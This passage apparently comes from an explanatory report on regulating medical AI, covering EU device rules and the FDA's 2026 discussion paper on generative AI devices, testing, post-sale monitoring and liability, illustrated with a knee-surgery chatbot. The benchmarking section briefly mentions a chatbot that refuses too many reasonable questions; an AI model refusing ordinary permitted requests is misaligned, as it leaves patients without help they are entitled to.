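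Health Action International's *Medical AI at Risk* (2026) warns that devices would remain high-risk in name while their safeguards depended on future rules with no guaranteed date. The industry group MedTech Europe replies in *Smarter regulation, not deregulation* that assessors would apply the same requirements through the device system, and that this system is better at judging AI in its clinical context. It accepts that the transition could leave a period when neither set of rules clearly applies.

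Hospitals' duties would be the easiest to lose, because device law mainly regulates makers. The Omnibus has already moved machinery out of the AI Act's direct scope. It requires the Commission to carry the Act's design requirements, including human oversight, into machinery law by August 2028, but Article 26 isn't among the provisions to be carried over. If medical devices were treated the same way, a maker would still have to build in a way to intervene, while a hospital might have no equivalent duty to assign someone competent to use it. The German Medical Association (2026) wants lawmakers not to move devices out of the Act's direct scope, or else to write both the high-risk requirements and Article 26 into device law.

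On 3 December 2026, the Parliament's health committee voted 28 to 3, with 6 abstentions, for a position that partly addresses this concern. Calea Europeană's *PE sprijină stimularea inovării și dezvoltarea de noi dispozitive medicale* reports that the committee wants to remove duplicate AI requirements and have the Commission propose rules tailored to devices. The committee also wants health institutions to have rules on documentation and human oversight for high-risk devices. The full Parliament expects to vote between 14 and 17 December, and must then negotiate the final text with the Council.

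## The FDA's 2026 proposals for generative AI devices

In November 2024, the FDA's Digital Health Advisory Committee discussed generative AI devices and stressed that keeping a trained human in the loop was "essential to ensure safety", according to the FDA's summary. On August 18, 2026, the FDA published a discussion paper on these devices with a risk framework that extends to fully autonomous action.

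The FDA hasn't rejected the committee's advice, because putting autonomous devices on a risk scale doesn't authorise any of them. The FDA's *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* is a discussion paper with 26 questions for the public. It is neither draft nor final guidance, and it changes no policy. It leaves open whether the FDA would need new legal powers, and specialists disagree about that. Mondaq's *FDA’s Generative AI Discussion Paper Signals A Break From The Past* (2026) predicts that the approach would almost certainly need new legislation. In *Regulating a Moving Target*, Lenz (2026) thinks the proposals for testing before sale fit existing processes, and that only the monitoring afterwards may need new powers.

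The committee had some evidence for its view. Nina Kottler of Radiology Partners, which has used AI extensively since 2016, described a study of generative AI that drafts radiology reports. Experts reviewed 3,000 reports and found clinically significant errors in 4.8% of the drafts. After radiologists edited the drafts, the rate was 1% or 0.5%; the FDA's *Digital Health Advisory Committee (DHAC) Meeting* (2024) gives both figures. The number of reports with serious errors therefore fell from about 144 to between 15 and 30, a drop of roughly 80% to 90%.

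These radiologists did far better than the dermatology doctors who caught only 34% of an AI system's mistakes. A likely reason is that radiologists can check the draft against the scan, which is independent evidence. A patient who asks a chatbot about leg pain has no similar evidence to check the reply against.

### Two axes of risk

The FDA suggests placing each function of a device on two scales. The first describes what the function does and how independently. The law firm Crowell & Moring (2026), in *FDA Seeks Input for Regulating GenAI-Powered Medical Devices*, lists four positions:

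1. It gives information without directing action, such as a score for the risk of future heart trouble.
2. It gives information that directs action, such as a strongly worded recommendation to seek emergency care.
3. It takes action under a health professional's supervision.
4. It takes action fully autonomously.

The second scale runs from limited to severe and describes the harm that could follow if someone relied on a wrong output. Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026) gives several of the FDA's examples, which fit on a simplified grid:

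| | Less severe if wrong | More severe if wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **Gives information or advice** | Using hydrocortisone for poison ivy | Going to hospital with chest pain, or changing a dose of long-acting insulin |
| **Takes action** | Prescribing antibiotics for confirmed strep throat | Ordering clot-dissolving treatment for a stroke |

The FDA would expect more evidence for functions with a higher combined risk, whether or not they use a language model. An automated insulin pump's combined risk would be near the highest, because the pump acts on its own and a wrong dose can kill. The FDA has approved such pumps, so it already accepts autonomy in some high-risk devices. It is harder to decide whether to accept autonomy in a device whose possible outputs nobody can list in advance.

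Lenz compares the two axes to the standard assessment of device safety, which combines the probability and severity of harm. As a device becomes more autonomous, people oversee it less and harm becomes more likely. That is reasonable if the people overseeing it catch its errors. Suppose two devices each make 100 serious errors in 10,000 actions. If supervisors catch 90% of the first device's errors and 30% of the second's, 10 and 70 errors remain. Both devices would be in the "supervised" position, although the second is seven times as dangerous.

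The FDA could correct for this by testing the supervisor together with the device. The law firm WSGR reports that the FDA recognises that the human-AI team may sometimes be the right thing to test.

The grid also leaves makers uncertain about what they would have to do. According to Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026), the FDA doesn't specify how much evidence each region would require or how the regions relate to the three legal classes of medical device. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026) supports the two axes but asks for objective criteria and worked examples. The Chamber, a business federation whose members include device makers and model suppliers, fears that sharp boundaries would lead companies to design for the categories instead of the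 actual risk.

### Why advice to patients may count as riskier

A hospital might give patients recovering at home from a knee replacement a chatbot that answers questions about pain, wounds and exercise, and tells them when to seek care. After this operation, calf pain can mean a blood clot, which can kill the patient if it travels to the lungs.

If a chatbot says that leg pain is probably a strain, a surgeon can examine the leg or order a scan, but a patient may simply believe it. The law firm Arnold & Porter (2026) reports in *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* that the FDA is considering whether functions for patients carry more risk for this reason, and is raising a similar question about generalists who use tools meant for specialists. This reasoning resembles that behind the rule that exempts some decision support software only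 if a professional can review the basis for its advice.

A disclaimer doesn't solve the problem. Suppose the chatbot replies, "This sounds like a strain, so rest the leg over the weekend. Talk to your doctor if you are worried." The patient now has a reason to wait, and the disclaimer gives her no new reason to worry. Hall Render's *FDA Seeks Input on the Future of GenAI-Enabled Medical Device Oversight* (2026) explains that the FDA considers advice more directive the more specific and personal it is, even if it avoids words such as "should".

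A chatbot's advice can also become more directive as a conversation goes on. A patient may start with a general question about swelling, and ten messages later the chatbot may be telling her which tablets to skip. The FDA is therefore considering whether to assess how a realistic conversation could develop.

The Chamber objects to treating every function for patients as riskier. It argues that a tool that prepares questions for a future appointment is much safer than one that recommends an immediate change in medication. The distinction is fair, because in the first case a doctor sees the patient before anything happens. But the reason for treating patients differently still holds whenever they can act on the advice before the appointment.

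Sending everyone to hospital isn't a safe default either. If 1,000 knee patients report calf pain and 50 have a clot, a chatbot that sends them all to the emergency department will miss no clots but cause 950 unnecessary visits. A patient who has waited six hours for nothing may ignore the next warning. The FDA therefore wants to count both missed emergencies and unnecessary referrals.

### Testing a device like a trainee doctor

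Nobody tests a doctor on every case she might meet. Medical schools and licensing bodies test her knowledge and reasoning, and then experienced doctors supervise her with real patients. The FDA is considering a similar approach for generative AI, starting with *benchmarking*, which means running the device through standard tests without patients. Innolitics lists ten elements, which the FDA would select according to the device's use and risk:

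| Group | Elements | A possible test for the knee chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| **Safety** | Recognising emergencies, staying within its purpose, and admitting uncertainty | A patient mentions calf pain in her third message and breathlessness in her ninth, and testers record when the chatbot tells her to get emergency help |
| **Clinical proficiency** | Medical knowledge, gathering information, calculation, and communication | A patient takes paracetamol and a cold remedy that also contains it, and the chatbot has to ask about both and add up the dose |
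| **Generalisability** | Reliability when questions vary, and performance across groups of patients | Testers ask the same question in formal English, in slang and with spelling mistakes |
| **Agentic competence** | Carrying out tasks safely, for devices that do so | The chatbot has to ask a nurse before it cancels a follow-up appointment |

A chatbot that refuses too many reasonable questions would also do badly. The company would set the methods and pass marks in advance, and the examiners would have to be independent of both the company and the model's supplier. A language model could be an examiner if it were also independent of both. The FDA wants companies to test the finished device, because the instructions and safety filters that a company adds can change how a foundation model behaves.

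The approach makes good use of an advantage that software has over people. A chatbot can go through 100,000 test conversations before any patient uses it, and no medical student could complete that many. The company can also repeat the tests after every update.

But passing an exam may mean less for a language model than for a doctor. A doctor who can answer hard questions about blood clots will almost certainly recognise a simple description of one, while a language model may miss it because of an odd phrase. The dermatology assistant CORA did much better on multiple-choice questions than on open-ended questions from case reports. A chatbot can also give the same bad advice about calf pain in every hospital that uses it, whereas a doctor with a mistaken belief endangers only her own patients.

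The Chamber dislikes the word "competency" because it suggests a general, human-like ability, and would rather have companies show how well a device performs each of its intended tasks. The FDA could accommodate this by setting a separate pass mark for each of the ten elements, so that good communication couldn't make up for missed emergencies.

Another weakness of public tests is that the answers may have been in a model's training data. The FDA asks whether independent organisations could keep test questions secret and run parts of the assessment. Lenz raises a more basic problem. Pass marks should follow from a clear description of what the device is supposed to do, but the FDA doesn't discuss how to write one for a device with such varied outputs.

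### Five ways to confirm the results

Benchmarks can't fully predict how a device will perform with real users, so the FDA would add *clinical confirmation*. It describes five forms, which become more rigorous and expose patients to more risk as they go on. For the knee chatbot, they could work like this:

1. **Retrospective evaluation.** The company runs the chatbot on messages that patients sent to nurses last year, then compares its replies with what happened to those patients. It can't find out how they would have answered the chatbot's own questions.
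2. **Shadow deployment.** Patients keep writing to nurses while the chatbot drafts replies that nobody uses. The messages are current, but the chatbot still never holds a conversation.
3. **Standardised patients.** Actors play patients, including one who mentions her calf only if the chatbot asks about it. This tests whole conversations safely, though only for problems that somebody thought to put in a script.
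4. **Clinician adjudication.** Surgeons judge the replies in real cases, possibly without knowing whether a nurse or the chatbot wrote them.
5. **Prospective study.** Patients use the chatbot and researchers follow what happens to them. The researchers may randomly assign some patients to ordinary care.

The FDA doesn't expect a prospective study for every device. The knee chatbot seems a good candidate for one because it could miss a fatal clot, but even a fairly large trial might not show whether it misses more clots than nurses do. If 1% of patients develop a clot with symptoms, a trial with 500 patients in each group would have, on average, only five clots per group. If the nurses missed none and the chatbot missed one, the difference could easily be due to chance. Actors could instead simulate 300 clot cases, which would measure the chatbot's miss rate much more precisely but less realistically.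 The FDA is asking for advice on how to choose sample sizes.

The result also depends on what the company compares the chatbot with. Innolitics quotes two of the FDA's options, the consensus of a panel of qualified clinicians and "a median clinician in practice". WSGR reports a third, the care patients would probably get without the device. Suppose a typical nurse recognises 95% of clots from a patient's description, the chatbot recognises 90%, and only 60% of patients with a clot would seek help without advice. The chatbot would then do worse than the nurse but much better than no advice.

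Comparing the chatbot with no advice is fair for a hospital that has no nurses to answer questions, but it would be misleading for one that plans to close its telephone line once it has the chatbot.

### Less certainty before sale, more monitoring afterwards

The FDA's most consequential question is whether it should sometimes authorise a device with more uncertainty about its benefits and risks if the company monitors it closely afterwards. The paper describes three forms of monitoring:

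- The company repeats the benchmarks on a schedule and after events such as a change of model.
- Independent clinicians review samples of real conversations.
- The company looks for drift, for instance if the hospital starts sending patients home sooner and they write about different problems.

The FDA also asks whether supervisory agents, like the one in the ADVOCATE programme, could do some of this work, and how to evaluate those agents.

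Innolitics, which proposed a version of this trade at the 2024 meeting, argues that a study before sale measures only one version of a device in one group of patients. It adds that such a study can bankrupt a small company before it sells anything, and that monitoring can find failures nobody predicted. Innolitics sells help with this kind of work, but its points are sound. Makers of conventional devices also find faults after sale, as the insulin pump recalls show.

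The main objection is that monitoring finds a failure only after patients have encountered it, so the trade moves some of the risk to the first users, who may not know they are part of the test. At the 2024 meeting, Steven Posnack suggested a "prescale" phase between authorisation and national release, which would limit this risk. The knee chatbot could start with 500 patients while nurses read every reply, and the company could expand only if they found few mistakes.

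The trade also requires a regulator willing to act on bad results. Public Citizen, a consumer group, asked the FDA in 2024 for procedures to remove unsafe generative devices promptly. Lenz notes that the FDA has suggested similar trades for other devices but has been reluctant to make them.

### What a sample can miss

Suppose the knee chatbot sends 10,000 replies a day and 1 in 10,000 is harmful. Clinicians review a random sample of 1,000 replies each month. If *p* is the share of harmful replies and *n* the size of the sample, the probability that the sample contains no harmful reply is

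(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.9999^1,000 ≈ 0.90

So in about 90% of months, the clinicians will find no harmful replies. On average, they will take more than ten months to find their first, and by then patients will have received over 300. This assumes that the clinicians recognise every harmful reply they read.

To have a 95% chance of including at least one, they would have to review about 30,000 replies. At two minutes each, that would take 1,000 hours.

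Random sampling is a good way to detect a general decline in quality, though a poor way to find rare, dangerous replies. If the share of replies with a wrong exercise instruction rises from 1% to 3%, the monthly sample will contain about 30 of them instead of 10, and the clinicians will almost certainly notice.

The company can improve its chances of finding harmful replies by sampling from subjects where they are more likely. Suppose conversations about calf pain, chest pain and breathlessness produce only 1% of the replies but half of the harmful ones. About 1 in 200 of those replies is then harmful, so a random sample of 1,000 would contain five harmful replies on average and would have a less than 1% chance of containing none. The company would still need some random samples of all replies, because the other half of the harmful ones are on subjects that nobody thought to target.

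Oversight can also start from the harm. Whenever a patient returns to hospital with a clot, someone could read her conversations with the chatbot and check whether it told her to wait. At the 2024 meeting, the patient advocate Grace Cordovano argued that patients can be humans in the loop, and asked for a structured way for them to report errors. Patients often can't recognise a bad reply when they read it, but they may realise a week later that it was wrong.

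Dale Webster of Google told the committee that large-scale monitoring is slow and expensive because people have to judge the generated text. Christopher Longhurst of UC San Diego wanted hospitals to share responsibility for local testing and monitoring. Committee member Thomas Maddox warned that small and rural hospitals may lack the data systems to do this, and that heavy requirements could leave their patients without the AI tools.

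### When the supplier changes the model

The company that makes the knee chatbot probably didn't build its foundation model. If the supplier updates the model, the chatbot may start answering questions about calf pain differently, even though the company changed nothing. The updated model could be better on average and still be more likely to reassure a patient whose calf pain might be a clot.

The FDA asks how companies should detect and respond to such changes. Contracts could require the supplier to give notice, and a company could insist on one fixed version. That works until the supplier retires the version, so the company needs to have tested a replacement by then. Innolitics suggests repeating a performance test every night to catch unannounced changes. This would reveal a general drop in quality, but a test of a few hundred questions can miss rare failures, just as a monthly sample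 can.

After a change, the company could rerun the original benchmarks and compare the results. A predetermined change control plan, like the one for UpDoc's insulin aid, could let the company make some changes without a new submission. Hall Render points out that such plans require companies to describe changes in advance, which is hard when another company decides what will change.

Device companies also often know little about the models they use. The FDA therefore suggests that model suppliers could voluntarily give the agency a confidential file on a model's design, training data, known failures and plans for updates. A device company could refer to the file in its own application without seeing all of it. According to Applied Clinical Trials (2026), the file wouldn't authorise the model for any medical use, and the device company would still have to prove that its product is safe.

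The FDA might learn from the file that a model handles some symptoms badly, while the company responsible for the chatbot doesn't know. Suppliers should at least have to tell their medical customers about known failures that affect safety. The FDA recognises that suppliers have little incentive to disclose anything, and asks what would make the files useful.

### Who answers for errors

The FDA had received more than 500 comments by November, according to *GenAI*, an article from RAPS, a professional society for regulatory specialists. *How should the FDA regulate generative AI in medtech?* (Reuter, 2026) reports that the comments came from patients, healthcare providers and device companies. The American Medical Association called for oversight in proportion to risk. The American Hospital Association had told the FDA in an earlier comment that existing device rules don't fully account for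 bias, hallucinations and drift, according to the trade magazine *24x7*.

Manufacturers have been more satisfied with the current system. After the 2024 meeting, their trade group AdvaMed argued that the FDA already had enough power to regulate generative AI, while the American College of Radiology wanted the agency to update its procedures (Al-Faruque, 2025, *Stakeholders disagree over FDA's regulatory approach to generative AI*).

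The sharpest dispute is over responsibility. In 2024, the committee favoured sharing it among manufacturers, health systems and the professionals who use the devices. Provider groups now want the FDA to hold developers responsible for safety and performance, arguing that developers are best equipped to evaluate their own tools (Vaidya, 2026, *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices*). On November 9, the AMA's policymaking body went further, voting to seek laws that protect doctors who decline to use an AI tool or follow its advice (NewsBreak, *AMA Seeks Legal Protection for Doctors Who Reject AI Advice*). It also wants vendors, manufacturers or distributors, not doctors, to be liable when a defective product harms a patient.

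The providers' case is strong for the knee chatbot, because the surgeon never sees the reply about calf pain and can't test or change the model. Their case is weaker for a drafted X-ray report, because the radiologist can compare the draft with the image and correct it. Her review cut serious errors by 80% or more, and she would have less reason to look carefully if she bore no responsibility.

Doctors, like developers, have an interest in the outcome. Moving liability to developers would give them a reason to find their own errors, but it could raise prices or keep small companies out of the market.

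Much would depend on what counts as a defect. Suppose the FDA authorises the chatbot knowing that it misses 10% of clots, because most patients would otherwise get no advice. When it misses one, the company can argue that the device performed as the FDA expected. The patient is still injured, and her surgeon did nothing wrong. The proposed trade would make such cases more common, because the FDA would authorise devices before anyone knew their error rates well. The FDA can require warnings and monitoring, but courts and legislators decide who pays compensation.

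### The first devices and the wait for guidance

Rick Abramson, who directs the FDA's Digital Health Center of Excellence, has described the goal as "formal policy guidance", with both a broad document and narrower ones on particular topics (Mondaq, *FDA Seeks Input On How To Regulate Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, 2026). In early November, the FDA was still planning to develop that policy, according to Reuter. Developing it could take years. Covington notes that the FDA published a discussion paper on AI devices in 2019 and an action plan in 2021, but key guidance only years later. In the meantime, the FDA made policy through its decisions on individual products, and authorised the first change control plans in 2020.

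The FDA's first decisions on generative AI may also concern devices with a human in the loop. In 2026, the agency gave at least two generative devices a breakthrough designation, which speeds up development and review but doesn't permit sale. Both devices, Cognita Chest X-Ray and Aidoc's First Read, draft findings from chest X-rays for a radiologist to review.
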